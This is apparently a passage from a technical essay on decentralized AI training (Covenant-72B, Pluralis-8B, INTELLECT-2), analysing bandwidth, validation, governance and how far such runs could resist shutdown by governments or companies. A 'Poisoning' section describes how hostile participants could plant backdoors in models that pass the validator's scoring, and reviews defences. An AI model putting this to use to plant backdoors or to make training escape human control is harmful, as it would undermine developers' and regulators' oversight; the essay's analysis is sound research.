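Decoupled DiLoCo could help a company keep training a model despite some government actions. Suppose the company has eight equal learners, one in each of eight countries, and four of those countries seize the machines. The other four learners still have recent copies of the model and can continue training. The remaining work would take about twice as long, but little completed work would be lost. Conventional training across the same sites would stop at once, and the company would have to restart it from a saved copy on its remaining machines.

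In the simulations, chips fail at random and come back after a while, so they don't test what happens when a government chooses what to close and keeps it closed. The obvious target is the synchronizer. Google runs it on ordinary processors, which fail less often than accelerators, and divides it into as many parts as there are learners. These precautions help against breakdowns, but someone with authority over the whole system could switch off all the parts together.

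The design also does not protect against a dishonest learner. The synchronizer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and it relies on each learner to report its own count. Google can trust its own machines to count correctly, but a stranger could report a false number and gain more influence over the model.

Common ownership of the sites matters more than any of these details. A company with learners in eight countries still has its headquarters in one of them, where the government can fine or arrest its managers. If that government orders the run to stop, the managers can shut down the sites abroad as well, and the threat of these penalties gives them a strong reason to do so.

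## Covenant-72B: training by strangers with server-grade machines

The startup Covenant AI organized the training of Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for contributing computing power to AI projects. Anyone with suitable machines could join without approval, and no single company owned the machines used. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the run as the largest decentralized one up to March 2026, in both model size and amount of computing.

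"Suitable machines" meant a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so whoever joined had to own or rent data-center hardware.

### The run

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Each peer trained a full copy of the model on its own server. In each round, the peers trained separately for 20 minutes, exchanged their weight changes, and started the next round from the same weights. At about 21 minutes each, the 6,190 rounds come to roughly three months.

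Each round used the work of at most 20 peers, and 16.9 on average. About 24 were submitting work at any time, so if one dropped out, another could replace it in the next round. At one point too few peers were taking part to process all the text on schedule, so the organizers extended the schedule.

At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can register several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

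Training Covenant-72B took about 480 billion trillion operations, counting six per weight per token. That is eight times as many as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and a little over half as many as Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as many as Covenant-72B.

### A model at the level of 2023

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centers, Llama 2 70B and K2 from the research group LLM360.

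| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2026 | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Weights | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
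| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |

Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 on two of the seven tests in the comparison and K2 on three. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final phase, in which the peers trained on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Before that phase it scored 62.5%, lower than both older models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models also learned from different texts. Covenant-72B probably benefited from better data than Meta had in 2023. Still, it came close to Llama 2 with just over half the computation, so the slow connections and unknown participants can't have hurt it very much. The model was already dated when it came out, and *ImportAI 449* calls it basically a standard language model of the kind people would have enjoyed using in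 2023 or 2024.

### What each peer sent

The peers used a method called SparseLoCo. It works like DiLoCo, except that each replica sends only a small part of its pseudo-gradient:

1. The peer trains for 30 steps and computes its pseudo-gradient.
2. It adds 95% of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds.
3. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block, whether positive or negative.
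4. It rounds each of these to one of four values and sends them along with their positions in the block.
5. It keeps everything it didn't send, including the rounding errors, for the next round.

Every peer then averages the contributions and applies the result to its own copy of the model, so all the copies match again.

The second and fifth steps are called error feedback, and they keep small but steady changes from being lost. Suppose a weight needs a change of 0.010 in every round, but only changes above 0.030 rank in the top 64 of its block. In the first round the peer keeps the 0.010. In the second it has 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.0195, and in the third about 0.0285. In the fourth round the total reaches 0.037, and the peer sends it.

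*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the paper that introduced SparseLoCo, reports tests on much smaller models. In a test with 512 million weights, eight replicas and 15 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo ended with an error of 2.76 and sent 512 megabytes per exchange. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 with 17 megabytes, almost matching the 2.69 of conventional training. Sending less surprisingly gave a better model, which the researchers explain by saying that the unsent remainder acts like DiLoCo's momentum and carries movement over from one round to the next. Choosing the largest values also matters, because the error rose to 2.98 when the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen values.

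Covenant-72B's organizers used stronger compression than had worked best in these tests, sending 64 of every 4,096 values (1.56%). With 16 replicas, that setting slightly beat DiLoCo when the replicas exchanged changes every 15 steps (2.76 against 2.77), but did worse at every 50 steps (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B's replicas exchanged changes every 30 steps, which is between the two. Nobody has trained a second copy of the model conventionally to measure how much the compression hurt performance, since that would be very expensive.

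### Two gigabytes per round

Each position needs 12 bits, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 places, and each value needs another two. For one block this gives:

4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits before compression

64 values × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits after compression

131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Lidin and colleagues report the same 146-fold reduction, so they must be comparing with 32-bit numbers. The reduction is about 37-fold compared with the 8-bit numbers that INTELLECT-1's peers exchanged.

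The positions take up six times as much space as the values. A more efficient encoding could cut each position from 12 bits to about 7.4, but the organizers found that the savings didn't justify the extra processing.

The whole contribution of one peer is then

72.7 billion weights / 4,096 × 896 bits ≈ 15.9 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second could send the compressed data in under four and a half minutes. Without compression, the upload would take almost 11 hours.

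### The 70-second exchange

A peer also has to download the contributions of all the others. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, with 20 peers whose connections carried at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. These numbers don't fit together:

Upload: 15.9 billion bits / 110 million bits per second ≈ 145 seconds

Download: 19 × 15.9 billion bits / 500 million bits per second ≈ 605 seconds, or about 10 minutes

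In 70 seconds, a 500-megabit connection can fetch about two of the 19 files. A more compact encoding of the positions wouldn't explain the gap, because the upload alone would take 97 seconds even at the theoretical limit.

The July 2026 version of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* repeats the 70 seconds and the two speeds without explanation. It also reports an average exchange of 12 seconds for an earlier model with 8 billion weights, which Lidin and colleagues say was trained by 15 peers with the same two speeds. If that model used the same compression, uploading one contribution would have taken 16 seconds, longer than the average reported for the whole exchange.

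Most likely, somebody wrote megabits instead of megabytes, which are eight times larger. At 110 megabytes per second up and 500 down, Covenant-72B's upload takes 18 seconds and the download takes 76, or about 63 with the average number of peers. The smaller model's exchange takes about 8 seconds in total. Both results are close to the reported times, allowing for possible overlap between transfers. But neither paper confirms the mistake, and peers might instead have moved some of the data while they were still computing.

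The difference matters for judging who could take part. If the speeds were really in megabytes per second, the peers had connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are normal in data centers but rare in homes.

The exchange time also affects the comparison with INTELLECT-1. With a 70-second exchange after 20 minutes of computing, compute utilization is 94.5%. If the exchange took the 12.5 minutes that the stated speeds imply, utilization would be 62%.

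Lidin and colleagues calculate that INTELLECT-1 spent 82% of its time computing, based on an average exchange of 8.3 minutes. Epoch AI's figures gave 84%. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives 83% for the same worldwide setup because it uses the median exchange, which was slightly shorter, and 96% for machines only in the United States. INTELLECT-1's peers also synchronized less often than Covenant-72B's, after every 100 steps instead of 30. If the 70-second figure is right, Covenant-72B wasted a smaller share of its time than the worldwide INTELLECT-1 setup, with a model seven times as large.

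### More peers, more downloading

Adding peers to a SparseLoCo run increases how much each peer downloads but not how much it uploads. With R peers, each one downloads R − 1 files of 2 gigabytes.

| Contributing peers | Download per peer per round | At 500 megabits per second | At 4 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 gigabytes | 10 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 100 | 197 gigabytes | 52 minutes | 7 minutes |
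| 1,000 | 2,000 gigabytes | 8.8 hours | 66 minutes |

With more than 147 peers, each would download more data than a complete, uncompressed set of corrections contains. Total network traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of peers, from about 760 gigabytes per round with 20 peers to about 2 million gigabytes with 1,000 peers.

INTELLECT-1's peers avoided this problem by passing data around a ring. Each machine added its own numbers to the partial sum it received and sent the result on, so the volume per machine was about twice the size of the model, regardless of how many took part. But the slowest link limited the speed of the whole ring. Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, so their software had to keep measuring the links and rearranging the ring. In Covenant-72B, a peer with a bad connection could miss the deadline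 without slowing anyone else.

A central server could also add up the contributions and send each peer only the total. The peers would download much less, but they would have to trust the server's total or check it themselves.

More replicas also make the model worse, as with DiLoCo. In tests of a model with 512 million weights and 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo's error rose from 2.78 with eight replicas to 2.88 with 32, even with the best compression setting for each. Twenty large peers are therefore much easier to combine than thousands of small ones, and the system's payment rules also favor large peers.

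### Scoring strangers' work

In Bitcoin, anyone can check a miner's work by computing a hash. A pseudo-gradient is harder to check, because its billion numbers could be the result of honest training, a copy of somebody else's work, or noise. INTELLECT-1 avoided the problem by admitting only contributors its organizers had approved. Covenant-72B instead relied on a system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet's first trial, on a model with 1.2 billion weights.

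A participant called a validator runs the checks. Some need so little computation that the validator can apply them to many peers in every round. For these, it checks whether a contribution arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a small sample of the peer's weights matches the validator's own copy of the model.

The main test is more expensive, so the validator applies it to a few peers at a time. It measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of the peer's correction, and measures again:

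score = error before − error after

A useful correction lowers the error and gets a positive score. Scores vary widely between rounds, even for a peer that behaves the same way each time, but the ranking of peers within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore ranks the peers it has just tested and uses the ranking to update each peer's long-term rating, much as a chess federation rates players from their game results.

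This test alone wouldn't stop a peer from copying another's correction, or from registering twice and sending the same correction under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns text to each peer and tests the peer's correction on both that text and other text. An honest peer's correction should improve the model more on the assigned text, because the peer has just trained on it. A copied correction lacks this advantage, and a peer whose corrections keep failing this comparison loses its rating.

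The final scores determine how much each peer earns and whether the others use its work. In the 2025 run, Gauntlet squared the scores before dividing the rewards, so that someone with ten chips would earn more by combining them into one strong peer than by registering ten weak ones.

Gauntlet doesn't require peers to follow a fixed procedure, which can speed up training. In the first half of the 2025 run, the model improved faster than one trained conventionally with the same number of peers and the recommended amount of data, probably because some participants tried to earn more by processing extra text or tuning their software.

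### The cost of checking

Lidin and colleagues don't state how much text the validator used for each test of Covenant-72B, but an example gives an idea of the cost. In one round, a peer trained on about 11.8 million tokens. Suppose the validator tests its correction on 100,000 tokens of assigned text and 100,000 of other text, before and after applying it. Making predictions takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training:

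Training: 11.8 million × 6 × 72.7 billion ≈ 5.1 billion billion operations

Checking: 400,000 × 2 × 72.7 billion ≈ 0.06 billion billion operations

Checking the work takes about a ninetieth of the computation needed to do it. In Bitcoin the share is negligible, and a laptop can do the checking. A Gauntlet validator has to hold the entire 145-gigabyte model, so it needs expensive accelerators of its own.

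Gauntlet's check is also less certain than Bitcoin's. It shows only that a correction helped with the sampled text, whereas a valid hash is practically impossible to produce without doing the work. And the validator can't test every peer in every round (it tested five per round in 2025), so a peer with a good rating may do some harm before its next test.

### Poisoning

A hostile participant may want to wreck the model or to change it secretly. To wreck it, a participant could send a single contribution with enormous numbers, which could dominate the average and undo weeks of training even if the validator excluded the sender immediately afterward. Covenant-72B's peers therefore scaled every contribution relative to the median size before averaging, which limited how much one peer could change the model in one round.

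This also makes it harder to use Long's emergency method of stopping a dangerous run with false gradients. An attacker would first have to submit work good enough to rank in the top 20, and would lose that place once the tests detected the false gradients.

Secret changes are harder to prevent. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that ordinary evaluations can miss backdoors, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Gauntlet's test has the same weakness, because a correction that improves predictions on ordinary text gets a good score whatever else it does.

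The paper found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models grow, even though larger models train on far more text. This is worrying for open training runs, where participants control what their own machines learn from. However, the experiments tested poisoned text in ordinary training. In Covenant-72B, a poisoned correction would also have had to survive compression and averaging with the work of about 16 other peers, and nobody has published a test of whether it would.

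More direct evidence comes from decentralized fine-tuning, in which participants adapt an existing model together. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), each participant trained a small add-on to the model and exchanged it with its neighbors. One hostile participant could plant a backdoor in the add-ons of neighbors who had never seen a poisoned example, and the attack worked on them 48–63% of the time. A defense that lets each participant test and reject its neighbors' add-ons without knowing the trigger in advance reduced this to at most 2.2%.

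That result is encouraging, but exchanging small add-ons among neighbors differs a lot from training a whole model from scratch, and an attacker who knows about a defense may find a way around it. *PoTS* (2025) instead has auditors check the training step by step to find backdoors early. This suits a developer who has promised to follow a particular procedure, but it would be hard to combine with Gauntlet, which lets participants train in any way that improves the model.

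### What the run depended on

The training itself could survive the loss of a peer. Every peer held a complete copy of the model, so when one left, the run lost at most that peer's work for one round.

A sudden large loss might do more harm than this suggests. INTELLECT-1's training went well as its network grew from 4 machines to 14, with some leaving along the way. But when four out of twelve disappeared at once, training became unstable and the organizers went back to a saved copy. Jaghouar and colleagues considered such losses rare in practice, which is reasonable for breakdowns, but a government raid could easily cause one. Covenant-72B's spare peers would have helped only if they were beyond that government's reach.

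Each new peer also needed a whole server with eight B200 chips. Twenty such peers had only 160 chips between them, about a hundredth of the number that trained Llama 3.1 405B. As with DiLoCo, people with one chip each couldn't have replaced a missing peer by joining together over the internet.

All the contributions passed through Cloudflare, an American company that stores and delivers data for other businesses. Each peer uploaded its file to its own Cloudflare account, and the others downloaded it from there. The participants therefore didn't have to connect to one another directly, and Cloudflare's network could handle the many downloads. But this also made Cloudflare a chokepoint, and in the 2025 paper Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system can be only as reliable as its cloud provider. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would have stopped. The interruption might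 have been short, because every peer still had the model and the software uses a standard interface that other storage companies also offer, though those companies have to obey court orders too.

The peers also needed a validator to choose whose work to use. Bittensor lets several validators score the peers and combines their results. But in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most money at stake supplied the list of chosen peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that later versions could remove. In their account of Covenant-72B, they again describe a single validator selecting the contributions.

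Bittensor itself registered the peers, paid them and published the locations of their files. It has no central office for a government to close, but a few people have a lot of influence over it, as Covenant-72B's organizers soon complained.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, about a month after publishing the model. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, it had been running three projects there: Templar for initial training, Basilica for renting out computing power, and Grail for later training by reinforcement learning.

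The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a network that was presented as having no one in charge. Three people jointly hold the keys needed to approve upgrades to Bittensor. Dare wrote that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he chose. Dare also alleged that Steeves had punished Covenant AI by cutting off the new coins its projects received, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting out its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure the company.

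Steeves, a co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, denied this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as writing that he couldn't suspend the payments and had no privileges beyond those of other TAO holders. He wrote that he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's projects because the projects weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the three keyholders.

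The published statements don't settle who was right about the payments. But Steeves's own explanation shows that a large investor can put pressure on a project without any special powers. On Bittensor, trading in a project's tokens affects how many new coins the project receives, so an investor can reduce the project's income by selling. Neither side disputed that three people hold the keys for upgrades. A government that could identify and compel them might be able to change the rules for everyone on the network.

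The dispute also affected what participants earned. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and was around $262 by the following day. Bitcoin miners also risk a fall in the price of the coin they earn, but no single company's departure would remove the team that writes their mining software. Steeves predicted that Covenant AI's former projects would run without an owner.

None of this put the finished model at risk, because Covenant AI had already published the weights under a license that lets anyone copy and use them. Dare wrote that the company would keep working on decentralized training outside Bittensor.

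## Pluralis-8B: training on home computers, and how far it could grow

Each of Covenant-72B's peers trained a complete copy of the model, so each needed a server with eight B200 chips. Pluralis Research, Alexander Long's company, wants people to be able to take part with a single gaming card. Its system, Agora, splits the model into seven consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each machine only one stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights.

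Splitting the model into stages reduces the memory each computer needs. Training takes about 16 bytes per weight (four each for the weight, its gradient and two running averages), or 138 gigabytes for the whole model. According to Pluralis Research's *Memory & Communication*, a middle stage has about 907 million weights, so it needs 14.5 gigabytes. Agora keeps part of that in the computer's ordinary memory. Meta also split Llama 3.1 into stages, but inside one building with very fast links.

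### One text through seven stages

The first stage turns words into numbers and contains the model's first six layers. Five middle stages contain four layers each, and the last stage contains the final six and predicts the next word. Several machines, called workers, each hold a copy of the same stage. The first stage had eight workers, each middle stage about 15, and the last 16.

A program called a trainer takes each text, 4,096 tokens long, through the stages:

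1. The trainer sends the text to a worker in the first stage, which runs its layers and returns the result.
2. The trainer passes that result to a worker in the second stage, and continues in the same way up to the seventh.
3. The last worker compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the error.
4. The trainer goes back through the same workers in reverse order. Each computes the gradient for its own layers, keeps it, and returns the information that the stage before needs to compute its own.
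5. Once the workers in a stage have together processed 2,048 texts, each updates its own copy of the stage with the gradients it has collected.

A trainer doesn't need a graphics card because it only passes data along. It handles one text at a time, so the run needed 745 trainers to keep the workers busy. Trainers send more texts to fast workers and skip workers that don't respond, so a broken machine doesn't delay the others.

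### 51 numbers instead of 5,120

The model represents each token by 5,120 numbers between two stages. At 32 bits per number, a text of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 million bits, which take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical middle-stage worker needed about 0.28 seconds for its computation, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

Agora reduces the data sent between machines about a hundredfold by restricting what each layer can add to the 5,120 numbers that represent a token. Every layer can add only combinations of the same 51 patterns. Both machines already have the patterns, so the sender transmits only the amount of each.

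Suppose each token has three numbers and there are two patterns, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). To send (3, 2, 8), a worker sends only 3 and 2, and the receiver recovers the original numbers exactly by computing 3 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 2, 8). With 51 patterns, the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

The restriction makes the model less flexible. Without it, a model of the same shape would have about 12 billion weights. In tests with about a billion weights, a restricted model's error fell just as fast as in a centralized run, but the tests ran for only about 10,000 steps.

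### Copies that never quite match

Each worker updates its own copy of a stage, so the copies drift apart. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so averaging all the weights takes 400 steps. A step took about 50 seconds, so this took about five and a half hours.

One such exchange is 181 megabytes for a middle stage, which takes about seven seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Training continues during the exchange. To keep the progress made in that time, each worker adds to its current weights the difference between the average and its weights when the exchange began. If a weight was 0.50 at the start, the average came out at 0.46, and the worker has since moved its own weight to 0.52, the new value is 0.52 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.48.

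Agora's workers never all hold the same weights, as DiLoCo's replicas do after each synchronization, so the backward pass for a text has to go through the same workers as its forward pass. In a smaller test that let other workers handle the backward pass, the model learned noticeably more slowly.

### The run

Training lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps alone and then opened the run to the public. In all, 176 operators contributed 330 nodes. Avraham and colleagues count 669 joins and 607 departures, including machines that left and came back. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that applied ever got in.

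The usual formula of six operations per weight per token gives the amount of computing:

6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations, or FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured a higher figure, 3.1 × 10^22 operations, probably because the formula leaves out some of the computation. By the formula, Covenant-72B took nearly 19 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 1,500 times as much.

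The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically perform. That is 63% of the efficiency of H100s training a similar model in a data center, a modest loss for machines on the open internet. But the network was small enough that about 25 H100s running at the data center's efficiency could have trained the model just as fast.

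The final error was 2.41. A centralized comparison run did slightly better, though it stopped after 27,000 steps. Both runs used the same 51 patterns and partial averaging, so the comparison is good evidence that unreliable machines did little harm, but it can't show whether the compression made the model worse.

Only some of the contributors used home computers. Of the contributors' nodes, 55% used RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, and another 22% used the L40S, a data-center card. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a home computer. Pluralis Research's *Agora Client* gives step-by-step instructions for renting a suitable machine from a cloud company.

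Contributors also supplied less than half of the computing capacity. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the total, and it ran another 20 machines in the middle stages. If those 20 were as fast as its other machines, contributors supplied about 44%.

### The price of smaller machines

Covenant-72B's peers trained alone for 20 minutes between exchanges. A contributor to Pluralis-8B processed about 80 texts a minute and had to exchange data with a trainer twice for each text, once in each direction.

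Pluralis therefore required a connection of 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The 60-megabit home line in Epoch AI's example would not qualify. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference during the run, but delay did. The contributors closest to Pluralis's machines processed 98 texts a minute on average, and the most distant processed 58. Part of that gap comes from hardware, because the closest contributors more often used L40S cards.

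The limit on delay also restricts where contributors can be. Pluralis's machines were in North America, and Pluralis Research's *Requirements* tells people to pick a location in the United States, Canada or Mexico, since machines elsewhere almost always fail the test. Bitcoin miners could move from Sichuan to Kazakhstan or Texas and keep mining, but a contributor to Pluralis-8B who moved that far from the other machines would have had to leave the run.

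Averaging can fail too. In a test on a model with about a billion weights, the researchers made some workers fail during the exchanges. The model's progress slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each exchange, and picked up again once the faulty workers were gone. This threshold comes from one experiment and may differ for other models. Agora now makes a worker shut itself down if it fails in two out of three exchanges.

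### Steady turnover and sudden losses

The 85% threshold concerns workers that stay in the network but keep failing to exchange weights. Workers that leave soon drop off the list of expected workers, so the threshold does not mean that training breaks down when 15% of the machines leave.

Pluralis-8B lost about 17 contributors a day from a group of about 60, and others from the queue took their places. A new worker can't help immediately because the copy it downloads is out of date. It first spends about seven hours catching up, with 400 steps of receiving averages and then 100 steps of practicing on real texts. This is quick enough to replace a few machines at a time, but a network that lost most of its workers at once would wait hours for replacements, even with a long queue.

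A large group of contributors left at once around step 40,000. The error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps, or one to three days, without anyone intervening. This is encouraging, because INTELLECT-1 had to go back to a saved copy after losing four of its twelve machines. But Pluralis had its own machines in every stage, and they helped keep the run going.

The pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so losing workers from one stage slows training more than losing the same number across all stages. According to Pluralis Research's *Fault Tolerance*, training stops only if a stage has no workers left. Suppose each of the five middle stages has 16 workers. If half of all workers drop out at random, the chance that a particular stage loses all 16 is 1 in 65,536 (2^16). If 90% drop out, that chance rises to about 19% (0.9^16), and the chance that at least one of the five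 stages is empty is about 64%.

Pluralis saved a copy every 500 steps, so the run could then restart from the latest one and lose up to seven hours of work. But someone who wanted to stop the run would choose which machines to shut down, and the eight in the first stage would be enough.

### What still depended on Pluralis

All contributors had to go through a single program, the Authorizer. It checked their hardware and connection, their identity (through a Hugging Face account), and whether they were running unmodified software. It then assigned them to the stage that most needed workers and gave them a digitally signed credential. Machines checked one another's credentials directly, so training could continue while the Authorizer was offline.

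But the credentials expire after a short time, and Pluralis can exclude a machine by not renewing its credential. If it stopped renewing all of them, the machines would soon refuse to connect to one another. Long warned in 2024 of networks that nobody could switch off, but his company could shut down its own network in this way. A government would also know whom to order to do it. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, names Long as the company's founder and chief executive.

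Several other parts were also in Pluralis's hands:

| Part | Its job | Could independent owners run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | Pass results between stages | Yes, since they hold no weights and need no graphics card |
| First and last stages | Read the text and compute the error | Yes, on machines with good connections |
| Averaging machines | Combine the workers' copies of a stage | Yes, but a dishonest one could give a whole stage false weights |
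| Saved copies | Let workers join and the run restart | Yes, but anyone who collected all seven stages would have the model |
| Authorizer | Admits workers and assigns their stages | Possibly, if several organizations shared the decision |

Pluralis doesn't have to own any of these parts, but the network needs the work they do. The Authorizer's job could be shared, as it is in Tor, where nine authorities vote on the list of relays. Sharing it would be harder here because admission is also Agora's main protection against sabotage. Agora has no equivalent of Gauntlet, which tests whether a peer's work improves the model, and Pluralis Research's *Overview* lists defenses against hostile participants as future work.

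The same page says that training should continue, more slowly, if a government forced cloud companies to cancel their contracts. Pluralis-8B could not have kept training, because its first and last stages ran entirely on cloud servers.

Later changes have made Agora less centralized in one way and more centralized in another. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* describes a newer version in which workers pass results directly to the next stage, without trainers. But machines in this version find one another through a central directory on Pluralis's own servers. Pluralis-8B had used a distributed hash table like BitTorrent's, and lookups became about ten times slower after contributors joined.

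### How large such networks could get

Even a network that no one could shut down would matter little to the AI race if it stayed as small as 25 H100s. In December 2025 the largest decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. But Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate it would close in about five years (4^5 = 1,024), though Epoch AI estimates five and a half.

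Such fast growth is easier from a tiny start, so Epoch AI looked at older networks to gauge the limits. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, about twice the figure Long gives. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. This assumes that volunteers' machines would be as productive training one model together as they were running Folding@home.

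Bitcoin suggests a higher limit. Epoch AI valued the network's equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying its hash rate by one mining company's costs. The same money would buy a data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Like Long's comparison of power use, this shows only how much people will invest in a network that pays them.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the largest decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer training runs, could train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much computation. It expected the fast growth to last three to six years, although at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

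Growth in 2026 appears to have been much slower than that. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a decentralized run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, but Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was still within the range Epoch AI had given for the largest runs of 2025. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists a newer model, Pluralis-13B, from September 2026. It has more weights than Pluralis-8B but was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, which works out to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Pluralis-8B.

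A single donor provided far more computing power. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced an openly documented run on computing power donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times as much computation as Covenant-72B used, but it doesn't come from a network of independent owners.

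Larger models would suit Agora better in one respect. If the model represents each token with twice as many numbers, the traffic between stages doubles but the computation quadruples, so workers spend a smaller share of their time waiting. But a model with more stages needs more exchanges for every text.

The number of machines is a bigger problem. Pluralis-8B had about 100 workers at a time, including Pluralis's own. A network would need about 60,000 such machines to match Llama 3.1 405B's training compute in 100 days, a hundred times the number of addresses that applied to join. Even if each of that model's 126 layers were a separate stage, every stage would have about 480 copies. Pluralis-8B had at most about 16 copies of a stage. Pluralis decided against adding more copies of the last stage, which was the slowest, because they would have drifted further apart.

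Recruiting so many people would probably also require paying them. Pluralis wants to sell access to the finished model and share the income with contributors, which works only if nobody can take the model and use it for free. A participant could try to collect the whole model by joining repeatedly and getting a different stage each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing neighboring stages from time to time in ways that cancel out. In a simple version, one stage would double its output and the next would halve its input. Stages collected at different times then don't work together, though stages from the same moment still do.

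In tests on two small models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the results. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched collection by further training needed at least 60% of the text required to train the model from scratch.

But this protection against theft would also make the network easier to destroy. Every Covenant-72B peer had a complete copy of the model and could have continued alone. If no participant in an Agora run may hold the whole model, the remaining participants can't replace a lost stage unless somebody has kept a matching copy of it, as Pluralis did in the Pluralis-8B run.

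## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning with work that divides easily

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were attempts to spread pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, over the internet. Pretraining is tightly coupled by default, so both projects needed special methods to reduce that coupling. Some other AI work divides easily, which is the strongest reply to the communication objection.

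After pretraining, developers usually improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. In 2025, Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way, using machines around the world.

### One round

An attempt at a task is called a rollout. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle of four steps:

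1. **Generate.** Machines called inference workers load the model and write answers to math and programming problems. Each round used 256 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 rollouts. No rollout depends on another, so this step is embarrassingly parallel.
2. **Score.** Software compares a math answer with the known solution, or runs a program against a set of tests. A correct attempt gets 1 and a wrong one 0. The software then subtracts the average for that problem. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Scoring needs almost no contact between machines either.
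3. **Update.** A training cluster computes gradients that make the above-average rollouts more likely and the others less likely. This step is tightly coupled, like ordinary training.
4. **Send.** The cluster sends the new weights to all the workers, which start the next round.

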